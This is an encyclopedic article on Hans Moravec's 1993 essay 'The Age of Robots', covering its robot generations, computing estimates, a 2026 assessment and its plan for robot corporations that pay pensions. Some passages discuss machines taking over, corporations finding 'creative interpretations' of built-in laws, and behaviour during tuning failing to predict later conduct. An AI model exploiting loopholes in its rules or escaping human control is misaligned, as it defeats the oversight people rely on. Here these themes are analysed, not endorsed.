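# Hans Moravec's 1993 essay "The Age of Robots"

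## The essay and its place between Mind Children and Robot

*The Age of Robots* is a forecast of about 8,500 words that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote in June 1993. It begins with four generations of "universal robots", Moravec's term for mass-produced machines that can do many physical jobs by running different programs, much as a personal computer can do many jobs with data. Each generation takes a decade and adds an ability: general perception and movement, then learning, then an internal model of the world, and finally reasoning. By 2040, robots have the general competence of human beings. Moravec then describes the consequences over three periods. In the short run (the early 2000s), machines displace so much labour that he proposes taxing the automated industries to pay everyone a pension. In the medium run (around 2050), humans are retired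 and live off corporations run entirely by machines, which have the law built into their motivations. In the long run (from 2100 on), the most powerful minds live in space, free of Earth's laws. Moravec calls them "Exes" because they are former humans or former company divisions. He expects them to create a "post-biological" world, in which the leading forms of intelligence are engineered and no longer depend on living bodies.

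### Moravec's robots and the puzzle they posed

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up in Montreal. According to his *Biography*, he built his first robot at the age of ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. As a doctoral student at Stanford University in the 1970s, he worked on a robot that carried a television camera and was controlled remotely by a large computer. Charles Platt's 1995 *Wired* profile, *Superhumanism*, describes how the program took pictures of a scene from several positions, inferred distances from them, used statistics to discard false matches, and planned a path around the obstacles before turning the wheels. By 1979 the robot reached its destination three times out of four, and it took five hours to travel 90 feet.

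The slowness put Moravec at odds with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and one of his thesis advisers. McCarthy thought the machines of the day were already powerful enough for full intelligence and lacked only the software. Moravec's work on vision led him to disagree, as he explains in the *Preface* to his later book *Robot* (Moravec, 1998). A single camera image contained a million points. The Stanford computer took seconds just to read every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. No program, however clever, can see in a tenth of a second on a machine that needs several seconds to read the picture. Moravec concluded that humanlike performance would take about a million times more computing power, and his forecasts since then have been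 about computing power.

In 1980 he moved to Carnegie Mellon, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. The first robots there used the Stanford approach about ten times faster and ten times more accurately, but Moravec still called them brittle because a chance combination of sensor errors could lead the program to a false conclusion and send the robot into a wall. Platt reports that in 1984 Moravec replaced the expensive cameras with ten-dollar sonar range finders and had the program map the space around the robot rather than just the objects in it. To his surprise, the new robot navigated reliably and fairly fast. This slightly supports McCarthy's view, because the gain came more from a better method and a simpler sensor than from a bigger computer.

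The essay starts from Moravec's experience at Stanford, which was a common one. By the mid-1960s, programs could prove logical and geometrical theorems, do calculus and play a decent game of checkers. When laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers in the early 1970s, the reasoning programs still performed at about the level of college freshmen, but even the best programs for controlling a robot needed hours to locate a few blocks on a tabletop and lift them, and many attempts went wrong. The gap remained twenty years later, when Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Writers on artificial intelligence now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

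Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and competition organised large parts of the brain for those tasks. Rational thought of the kind that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain does it badly in an absolute sense, but nobody noticed until computers gave people a competitor. People also didn't appreciate how hard seeing is, because every human being and most animals can do it. This explanation suggests a research strategy of building up machine abilities in roughly the order in which animals acquired them, with the expectation that the oldest skills will need the most computing.

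The evidence for this is suggestive, but it fits less neatly than the essay implies. In *The Universal Robot*, the essay's immediate predecessor, Moravec (1991) compared people with the average computer of the day on three kinds of task. At arithmetic the computer was a million times more powerful. A machine had calculated pi to a billion decimal places in 1989, whereas William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits by hand and got everything after the 527th wrong. At chess and theorem proving the two were about equal, and at perception and movement the computer was a million times less capable. This ranking matches the evolutionary account, since machines did best at what people learned last. But Moravec also complained in that paper that reasoning programs had no common sense, and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.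 Computers had mastered reasoning only in narrow domains with a few clear rules. Everyday reasoning was as far out of reach as everyday vision, which suggests that the amount of background knowledge a task needs matters at least as much as its evolutionary age.

### From Mind Children to the essay

Moravec's first book, *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988), supplied two ideas that the later texts draw on. One is that intelligent machines are humanity's offspring. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, a review intended for the science fiction magazine Analog, Tom Easton (1997) summarized the reasoning that, because minds make people distinctively human, the children of our minds are our children in the more important sense. Moravec supported the idea with an argument about heredity. People inherit culture as well as DNA, and culture already holds far more information and evolves much faster.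 A fully intelligent robot would mark the point when the cultural inheritance can continue without the biological one.

The other idea is an operation that would let living people join their descendants. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes it in detail. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to try out the simulation in place of the living tissue. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next. In the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which is connected to a new artificial body while the old one dies. The transferred mind can then run a thousand times faster, make copies of itself and merge its memories with those of other people. Some readers were appalled. Platt reports that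 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called its ideas "horrific".

"The Universal Robot", written in July 1991, is about half as long as the 1993 essay and was published widely. In *Publications*, Moravec lists printings in Analog, the Siemens company review and the proceedings of a NASA symposium held three months before he finished "The Age of Robots". Much of the later essay comes from it. The abstract is nearly identical, the paragraphs on reasoning and perception recur almost word for word, and the four generations have the same decades and order of faculties, although Moravec expanded each of them in 1993 and added a figure for computing power. He cut an opening passage on the instincts of hunter-gatherers but returned to the theme in his discussion of the medium run, where he argues that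 people are well suited to idleness.

The 1993 essay ends very differently from the 1991 article. In 1991 Moravec described the economic future in a few sentences: machines run the companies, production moves into the solar system, and humanity stays behind on a "nature preserve subsidized from space". He then asked whether individuals might join the adventure, and closed the article with the brain operation as his answer. In 1993 he replaced the operation with the economics, the laws for corporations and the Exes, which together take up more than half of the essay. Mind transfer remains in a sentence that refers readers back to *Mind Children*, and Moravec now treats it as a problem of public safety. A person rebuilt as an expandable robot would be powerful and not bound by corporate law, so he would allow the change only for people who give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth.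 His question has shifted from what a person could become to what others should permit, and most of what is new in the essay comes from this political question.

### A chapter of an unfinished book

Moravec conceived the essay as part of a book, a sequel to *Mind Children* called *The Age of Mind*. *Hans Moravec's Speech* (Moravec, 1992), a text that circulated on the discussion network Usenet that October, announced the book as due from the publisher Bantam in about a year. In places the essay refers to material it doesn't contain. Its abstract ends with a sentence missing from the 1991 version, in which machines convert "coarse physical nature" into thought, but the essay stops well before that happens. Moravec also promises that "later we'll see" cheap and clean ways of moving large masses to and from Earth, but never returns to the subject. The missing passage was very probably about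 a space elevator. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Dike Blair, who had previewed the manuscript and expected the book early in 1994, asked about the elevator in its fourth chapter. Moravec had also worked out the mathematics of one such design in the 1970s.

The essay was that fourth chapter, or a version of it. In July 1993 Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, criticised it on the mailing list of the Extropians, a Californian movement of technological optimists. Hanson saw in it two incompatible visions, a peaceful socialist Earth and a ruthless scramble in space, and suspected that Moravec had avoided choosing between them by putting them in different places. Moravec conceded much of this in his reply, preserved in the Extropians Digest (1993). In the easiest future, he wrote, "the robots simply take over as soon as they can". His arrangement for Earth would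 hold them off a little longer, "but only for chapter 4". He then posted the start of chapter 5, in which the protected Earth does not last. Someone who reads only the essay could easily think Moravec was more hopeful than he was that the arrangement would last.

Bantam never published the book. By 1995, according to Platt, Moravec was looking for another publisher. Easton, who had read the manuscript under the title *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots*, wrote that Bantam had cancelled the project. In April 1997 Moravec was rewriting it for Oxford University Press. The title changed again because the editor found "Mind Age" too ambiguous, according to a message that Easton passed on in *H. Moravec update (II)* (1997). The book came out in November 1998 as *Robot: mere machine to transcendent mind*.

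The parts of the essay correspond to chapters of *Robot* (Moravec, 1998). Chapter 4, "Universal Robots", covers the four generations, and chapter 5, "The Age of Robots", takes over the essay's title and its plans for a retired humanity. Chapter 6, "The Age of Mind", covers the long run, in which robots colonise space and then dissolve into what Moravec, in his synopsis of the book, calls "increasingly pure thinking stuff". The essay's remarks on tribal life grew into part of chapter 1, and its opening on the state of robotics corresponds to chapters 2 and 3.

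*Robot* also goes further than the essay. Its seventh chapter, "Mind Fire", imagines a universe in which physical law matters less than the purposes and interpretations of minds. In the synopsis, Moravec separates "tame" superintelligences, which people could induce to support them for a while, from "wild" ones, to whom the future belongs. He also had five more years of evidence, including a computer's defeat of the world chess champion and vans that had driven themselves for thousands of miles on public roads. But the mobile household robots that *Mind Children* had led him to hope for did not exist in 1998, so he moved the first universal robots to about 2010, a decade later than in the essay. His date for humanlike performance also slipped by a decade between the two books. In 1988 he expected it in forty years from a ten-thousand-dollar computer, and in 1998 he again expected it in forty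 years, but from a thousand-dollar computer.

### The Extropians

Extropians who had argued about the essay by email were the first to publish it in English. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a sympathetic but critical portrait, traces the group to Max More, an Oxford-trained philosopher who published the first issue of the magazine Extropy with a friend in 1988, in 50 copies. A mailing list followed in 1991. The name is meant as the opposite of entropy, and members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Most were also radical libertarians. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, described them as wanting to privatise the oceans and the air.

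Goertzel describes Moravec as one of the Extropians' heroes. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1993) appeared in their magazine, Extropy, in March 1993, before the essay did. Moravec wrote it as a talk for librarians, and it describes a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. He argues that human minds transferred into such a network would fare poorly, like someone in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, and would replace one part of themselves after another until nothing human remained. The Extropy Institute held its first conference on 30 April and 1 May 1994 at a Sheraton hotel in Sunnyvale, California, according to *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94* (Whitaker, 1994), a notice for prospective guests. "The Age of Robots" fills pages 84 to 100 of the proceedings, which More edited. A German translation had already appeared in a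 Zurich economics quarterly in March.

It was an odd text for libertarians to print, because in it voters would tax every robot company on Earth. Moravec also told Blair that redistribution of the kind socialist societies practise was the only answer to full automation, despite his own "free-market reflexes". Goertzel's description of him as an extreme anti-socialist therefore doesn't fit his politics. Goertzel bases it on a 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, in which Moravec called the social and economic effects of robots "largely irrelevant", since people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. That remark is harsh, and it agrees with what Moravec told Hanson about the later chapters.

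## Universal robots in four generations

The essay's social forecasts depend on universal robots, which nobody could buy in 1993. Industrial robots then cost as much as houses, and Moravec estimated that their computers could just about simulate the nervous system of an insect. These robots painted and welded cars or assembled electronics, mostly by repeating movements that engineers had fixed in advance. A universal robot would run different programs for different jobs, such as cleaning the house, weeding the lawn or tuning certain types of car. Moravec expected factories, warehouses and offices to buy the first ones, and households to follow as the price fell.

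Moravec wanted the robot to have roughly human size and strength because it would work in places meant for people. It also had to manage stairs so that it would not be stuck on one floor. In his 1991 article "The Universal Robot", Moravec gave it wheels on long adjustable suspensions, since legs used too much power, and two or more arms with dexterous hands. Better batteries and composite materials would bring it down to about a person's weight. Laboratories already had versions of most of these parts, but they lacked the necessary computer, which had to be about a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots of the time.

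### From reptile to human

The 1991 article follows one chore, making Beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen, through the first three generations.

The first generation (2000–2010) has 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), which Moravec compares to a reptile's brain. Its new ability is general perception and movement. The robot can keep a coarse map of its surroundings while it drives, and when it stops it can map a worktop in detail, find the objects on it and plan its arm movements. It follows its cooking program exactly, and Moravec gives it "the personality of a washing machine". If its elbow hits a cabinet while it chops beef, this will happen every time, and the owner must find the robot another place to work or ask the software company for a fix.

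The second generation (2010–2020) has 30,000 MIPS of computing power, a mammal's level, and learns by conditioning. Its program lists several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and rates the desirability of each with a number. Separate programs detect trouble and lower the numbers for whatever the robot has just done, while others raise them when a job goes well. If the robot bumps into things often enough while chopping with one hand, it switches to the other. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the essay, owners can also train the robot like a circus animal, with spoken cues of "good!" and "bad!". But the robot has to make all its mistakes in a real kitchen, and if a recipe keeps going wrong, the conditioning programs could block that recipe altogether.

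With 1,000,000 MIPS, the third generation (2020–2030) reaches the level of a primate and gains a world simulator, a running internal model of the robot and its surroundings. To maintain it, the robot has to recognise almost everything it senses and link each object to a learned model of how such things behave. It can then practise cooking the Stroganoff many times in simulation, adjusting the same numbers as before when it bangs its simulated elbow, and probably succeed at its first real attempt. By running the simulation slightly ahead of events, it can preview an action and cancel it if the result looks bad, which Moravec calls "a kind of consciousness". If the simulation includes people, the robot can watch someone cook and write a program to do the same.

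The third-generation robot still relies on outside programmers for complicated jobs. The fourth generation (2030–2040), with 3,000,000 MIPS and human-level competence, adds a reasoning program that can query the simulator about such things as whether a knife is on the countertop or whether a person is angry. Moravec doesn't extend the Stroganoff example to this generation, but by his description the owner could ask for dinner and the robot would write the cooking program itself. His own example is a robot that hears that water is running in the bathtub. It adds the water to its simulation, finds that the tub will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap, although nobody has given it a rule about bathtubs.

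The simulator also saves the reasoning program from wasted effort. Moravec's precedent is a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1959. Before trying to prove two triangles congruent, the program constructed an example with random numbers and measured the triangles. If they didn't match, it dropped that line of proof.

### How abilities move from the factory to the robot

In Moravec's explanation of this sequence, robot makers first develop each ability on supercomputers, and about a decade later robots have enough computing power to do the same work.

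In 2000, factory supercomputers with about 100,000 MIPS learn skills such as grasping, and the first-generation robots receive the finished skills. By 2010 the robots do some of this learning on board. The supercomputers, now at about 3,000,000 MIPS, simulate whole robots at work, because testing thousands of rough conditioning programs on real machines would be slow and dangerous. The simulations use thousands of learned models of everyday events, such as how likely a given grip is to lift a given object, built from data collected by robots already at work. In the 2020s the robots run the simulator on board. The supercomputers, now at 100,000,000 MIPS, are used for reasoning. Given a goal, such as assembling a robot from a design, they find a plan by proving a theorem. Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, had planned this way since the late 1960s, but its 0.1 MIPS computer could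 handle only a few blocks. In the 2030s the robots do this reasoning on board too.

### The computing estimate

Moravec based the MIPS figures on the retina, which he considered the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. According to the third chapter of *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. In the 1993 essay, he took the whole brain to be equivalent to ten thousand retinas, or 10 million MIPS.

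Moravec based the dates on the growth of computing power, which he put at a thousandfold every twenty years, or about 32-fold a decade. Starting from 1,000 MIPS, the later generations should have about 32,000, 1,000,000 and 32,000,000 MIPS. His first three figures fit, but the fourth is 3,000,000, only three times the third and less than a third of his estimate for a human brain. It also breaks the factory pattern, in which each generation of robots has about a third of the power of the previous decade's supercomputers. The 1994 version has 30,000,000, which fits both patterns, so the essay's figure is almost certainly missing a zero.

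Later in the decade, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to about 100 million MIPS. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that he had at first scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, but switched to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He then revised the generations to match in two magazine-style articles, *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, and *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003). *Robots, After All* calls the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

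| | 1993 essay | 1994 version | 1999 article | 2003 article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation (MIPS) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Second generation | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Third generation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Fourth generation | 3,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 300,000,000 |
| First universal robots | 2000–2010 | 2000–2010 | about 2010 | about 2020 |

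The predicted wait for the first universal robot grew from about ten years in 1993 to eleven in 1999 and seventeen in 2003. Moravec (1998) gave a reason to expect this in the preface to *Robot*, where he wrote that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", because evolution did not take equal steps. Our ancestors took 300 million years to get from insect-like nervous systems to something like a lizard's, then 150 million to reach the mouse, 70 million to reach the monkey and 50 million to reach the human. If the 42 years from 1998 to 2040 are divided in the same proportions, the lizard arrives in 2020, the mouse in 2031, the monkey in 2036 and the human in 2040. The evolutionary parallel therefore supports a much later start than the essay's equal decades, followed by very fast progress.

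### Objections from Hanson and Sandberg

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) builds on the same estimate. In it, Moravec argued that AI improves at the same pace as its researchers' computers, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. An online journal published the paper and a set of replies.

Robin Hanson, who had criticised the essay in 1993, thought Moravec had picked convenient examples. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson noted that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because these fields seemed to be limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, there was no reason to expect progress on their problems to follow the speed of computers.

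Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether hardware speed would also determine how quickly the terabytes could be collected. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, but he still thought computing was then the main limit. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the data and experiments. This part of the forecast is weak because it depends on robots selling in large numbers before they are clever, and the small companies that tried to sell them in the 1980s had failed.

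Hanson also asked why, if computing power was the limit, the field shouldn't fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have powerful enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with ten-million-dollar supercomputers would have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. This implies that progress is also limited by the number of experiments, which the MIPS figures leave out.

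Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued that the retina may be a poor sample of the cortex, because the retina is a flat, highly optimised and repetitive piece of tissue while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too low. One of his two calculations supports this, giving 10 billion MIPS from a count of the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex. The other gives less than Moravec's figure. By Sandberg's count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which at 1,000 MIPS per retina comes to 1 to 10 million MIPS.

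Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He conceded that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent. The estimates in this exchange range from one million to ten billion MIPS. At the essay's rate of growth, computers would take about 27 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest, so the retina comparison was too imprecise to assign each generation to a particular decade.

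### The forecast in 2026

Computer speeds kept up with Moravec's schedule. By his account, high-end desktop machines reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999 and the figure was common in personal computers by 2003, early in the decade he had set for the first generation. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second. Counting each operation as one instruction, this is two billion MIPS, twenty times Moravec's later estimate for a human brain. That overstates the computer's power, because these are very low-precision operations for neural networks, while Moravec's typical instruction was something like adding two ten-digit numbers. Even divided by a hundred, the figure is well above the million MIPS that he expected robots to have in the 2020s.

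Moravec's universal robots have not arrived. Humanoid robots exist in some numbers, but few of them do useful work. *The global humanoid robot index*, on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, with most of the recent growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis from the investment site Nexithon Technologies, quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand are working. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. The company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to *Гуманоиды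 наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian magazine Компьютерра (Computerra).

The best evidence on what a robot can do alone in a strange house is a test that the company Figure published on 17 September 2026. Its humanoids completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, as Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, which in the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, without a single safety intervention by a person. But Figure had already trained the robots on these three chores in other places, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, so only the homes and the objects were new. This is well short of Moravec's first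 generation, which was supposed to run almost any household program reliably by 2010, and the essay's timeline puts 2026 in the middle of the third generation.

Moravec was more successful in predicting how robots would learn. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's Cube by training its controller entirely in simulation, with the physics varied at random so that the skill would work on a real cube. This is close to the training by factory supercomputers that he predicted for 2010. In 2022 a four-legged robot in the DayDreamer project at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to walk in about an hour by building a predictive model from its own sensor data and practising inside it. Moravec expected this kind of rehearsal in a world simulator at about that time, although he imagined engineers assembling the simulator from thousands of separately trained parts, whereas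 DayDreamer learned its model as a whole.

The gap between AI's reasoning and its perception has narrowed, but perception still lags behind, as Moravec described. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. According to the same paper, AI has made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures on visual puzzles to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models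 all failed the same 62% of the counting questions in all three runs, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was not yet among them.

The results of these tests partly reflect what their designers were looking for. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. In *FlowBench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged which objects in a scene were closer together, or further left, 94% of the time, compared with 87% for people, though the model and the people answered different sets of questions. In 1991 Moravec estimated that computers were a million times worse than people at perception. No gap of that size remains for still pictures, and the larger gap is now in using the hands.

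Moravec's biggest mistake was to predict that the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robotics. He expected the conventional AI industry to develop language and reasoning, which robots would adopt in the 2030s. That industry delivered both before anyone had a working first-generation robot, using programs that learned mainly from text and pictures and had no body. He also expected ordinary programs to borrow common sense from robots' simulators, but robots have mostly borrowed it from ordinary programs instead. Figure's *Helix* is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and requests in plain language into movements, and Wallstreetcn reports that Figure built its second version on an existing model trained on images and text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, likewise found that knowledge from other sources of data was essential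 for a robot that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes entirely new to it.

Figure's test also bears on Hanson's question. The company compared two versions of its latest model that had the same design and training on the three chores. The version that had first learned from a huge collection of recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 56% of trials, while the other succeeded in 9%. Knowledge made the difference, as Hanson had suspected, although Moravec could fairly reply that learning so much requires very large computers. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for these models.

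In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skills once their computers could match the whole brain. Taken at face value, the hardware has passed that point, and robots still can't reliably make a bed. He thought this would reveal some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. The jump from 9% to 56% suggests the simpler explanation that robots have had too little experience.

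## A retired human race supported by robot corporations

Moravec expected full automation to displace workers as the industrial revolution had, but on a much larger scale. The industrial revolution put millions of home workers out of business and left them competing for too few jobs tending the new machines. Political change eventually distributed the gains more widely. Working hours fell by half, so factories needed more people and had to pay them better. Moravec told Blair that unions had achieved this by spreading the work among more workers, but that their solution had "run out of steam". Robots would be so productive that the average working day would have to fall almost to zero for everyone to keep a job.

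### From wages to a pension

The essay's economic argument assumes that robots take over the primary industries, such as farming and manufacturing, and that people then earn their living from services, mostly by amusing one another. In Moravec's view, a service economy works because people employed in the primary industries spend their wages on services, and the service workers use that money to buy food and other essentials. Robots don't buy services, so once they have replaced the last farm and factory workers, money flows into the industries when people buy food but doesn't return as wages. In the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

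Owners would still have money after more efficient robots replaced workers, because a company can't replace a shareholder who refuses to sell. Moravec compares the result to a feudal society in which capital takes the place of land, robots are the serfs, and everyone else lives by serving the owners. He thinks a majority with free time, good communications and the vote would not put up with this for long, and would tax the automated industries to pay themselves an income.

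Moravec wanted to support people through Social Security, the American state pension. There would be too few workers to support the large generation born after the Second World War, so the government would have to top up the system from general taxes, including taxes on companies. Voters could then enlarge the subsidy and lower the retirement age in stages "towards birth", starting with workers whom automation had pushed out of the job market. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing a long, comfortable retirement for the whole human race.

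Moravec also mentions an alternative from James Albus, a roboticist at the National Bureau of Standards, who wanted to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec dates the idea to the early 1980s, but Albus (1976) had published *Peoples' capitalism*, subtitled "the economics of the robot revolution", years earlier. The economist James Meade, in *Property Owning Democracy*, likewise imagined an automated economy in which every citizen received a large part of their income from property. Moravec's remark about shareholders supports Albus's plan better than Moravec's pension proposal, because citizens would own their shares, whereas a pension would depend on what the government decided each year. However, people could sell their shares and end up working for others.

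Moravec expected these changes in the early 2000s, but none has happened on time. In 1995 he told Platt that European unemployment had reached about 15% and would essentially never come down. The European Union's rate was about 6% in 2025. The United States is raising its full retirement age from 65 to 67. But the robots he predicted are also behind schedule, so the missed predictions don't show what would happen if machines could do nearly every job.

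The argument needs two corrections. First, farming and manufacturing now employ only about one American worker in ten, yet the service economy functions, because companies also pay people through dividends, taxes and purchases of services. Money would stop reaching people only if automation also ended most of these payments. Second, robots may have no use for concerts, but their companies need energy, materials and machines, and could buy them from one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an economy that keeps growing while almost all its activity serves AI systems. Companies in such an economy would stop producing food they couldn't sell, so it wouldn't pile up in warehouses. People therefore couldn't rely on companies needing them as customers, and their income would depend on their power to tax.

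### Following the money

Moravec expected large countries to lose importance and people to return to living in small "tribes", which would set their own taxes. As an invented example, suppose that a tribe has 1,000 members and ten robot corporations. Each corporation owes 1 million credits a year in tax, so the tribe collects 10 million and pays every member a pension of 10,000. The members spend all of it on the corporations' products. Payments between corporations cancel out, so together they take in 10 million, exactly what they owe in tax, and the cycle repeats.

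Some corporations would sell more than others, however. One that sold 1.2 million credits' worth of products would have 200,000 to spare, while one that sold only 800,000 couldn't pay its tax and would go out of business. Moravec expected this to force companies to keep inventing things, because ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn the tax.

Suppose the tribe votes for a pension of 12,000 and raises the tax on each corporation to 1.2 million. If there were no other tribes, this would change little, since the members would spend 12 million and the corporations could cover the tax by raising prices. But a neighbouring tribe still charges 1 million, and corporations can sell to both tribes from either place, so five of the ten move. The first tribe now collects 6 million, and its pension falls to 6,000, well below the original level. Moravec compares such tribes to earlier ones that overburdened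 their ecology, and expects them to "learn modesty of expectation".

The same competition could push pensions too low. If the neighbour cuts its tax to 900,000 to attract more corporations, the first tribe has to follow, and both pensions shrink. Each corporation gains by paying less tax, even though lower pensions would reduce the corporations' total sales. The essay treats low taxes only as an opportunity for poorer countries to attract industry. In his interview with Blair, Moravec suggested a remedy. International rules, set by something like the United Nations organisations or the World Bank, would require a robot company to pay tax to the local population wherever it settled. But thousands of small tribes would probably find it harder to agree on such rules than today's countries do.

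### Laws that corporations want to obey

Voters would have to collect this tax from companies far more intelligent than themselves. Moravec wanted only humans to vote, and called the vote one of the very few advantages they would have left. He had few qualms about denying it to machines. Enslaving people takes force and indoctrination because they inherit other needs, but engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. The law already lets corporations own property and make contracts without giving them a right to life, so a government could fine, restrict or dissolve a robot corporation like any other.

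To prevent offences, Moravec wanted to build the law into the corporations' motivations. He imagined a corporate mind built like a fourth-generation robot, with conditioning programs that would determine what the corporation wanted by rating the expected outcome of each plan. Humans would require these ratings to cover corporate law, human rights and antitrust rules, with weights to settle conflicts, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A plan that included tax fraud would get a bad rating, so the corporation would not want to carry it out. Moravec admitted that corporations might find "creative interpretations" of their inbuilt laws, so the laws would need a period of tuning.

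An accident or human malice could still produce a rogue corporation. Moravec therefore added police clauses, which would make the law-abiding corporations refuse it services or suppress it by force. Antitrust provisions would limit collusion and split overgrown companies into competing ones, so that no company became too powerful for the others to control.

In the 1995 interview, Platt asked whether robot corporations would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, as human businesses do. When Moravec brought up the police and antitrust clauses, Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to fix the failure of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing these laws and building them in would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century. He still considered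 his forecast "at least 50 percent probable".

Police clauses are also weak against errors that corporations share. They work when one corporation goes wrong and the others recognise it as an outlaw, but the others have the same inbuilt laws. If a badly worded tax rule leads one corporation to a harmful interpretation, it will probably lead many others to the same one, and none of them will see a crime to suppress. Splitting large companies wouldn't help, because the parts would inherit the same rule.

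Lawyers have revived the idea of inbuilt laws. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code, which is close to Moravec's sets of axioms. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so developers could train them to follow a much larger body of law. This makes Moravec's proposal more practical than it was in 1993.

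But an AI system can understand a law without being disposed to obey it. Developers try to instil that disposition through training, and it has to hold in situations the training didn't cover. During Moravec's tuning period, people would correct only the bad interpretations they noticed. A robot corporation would constantly invent products and enter situations nobody had anticipated, so its good behaviour during tuning would be fairly weak evidence of how it would behave decades later.

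### Oil states and Switzerland

Even perfectly obedient corporations would support people only if governments passed the money on. Moravec's main evidence that they would was the richest Arab oil states, where foreign workers paid with oil money did the work that robots would do. Within one generation, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates gave their citizens free health care and education, along with undemanding government jobs or welfare, which he credited to a tradition of tribal sharing. Most citizens seemed to him content to live their lives. This fitted his view that hunter-gatherers had evolved for plenty of leisure, since an afternoon of fishing or picking berries could feed them for days.

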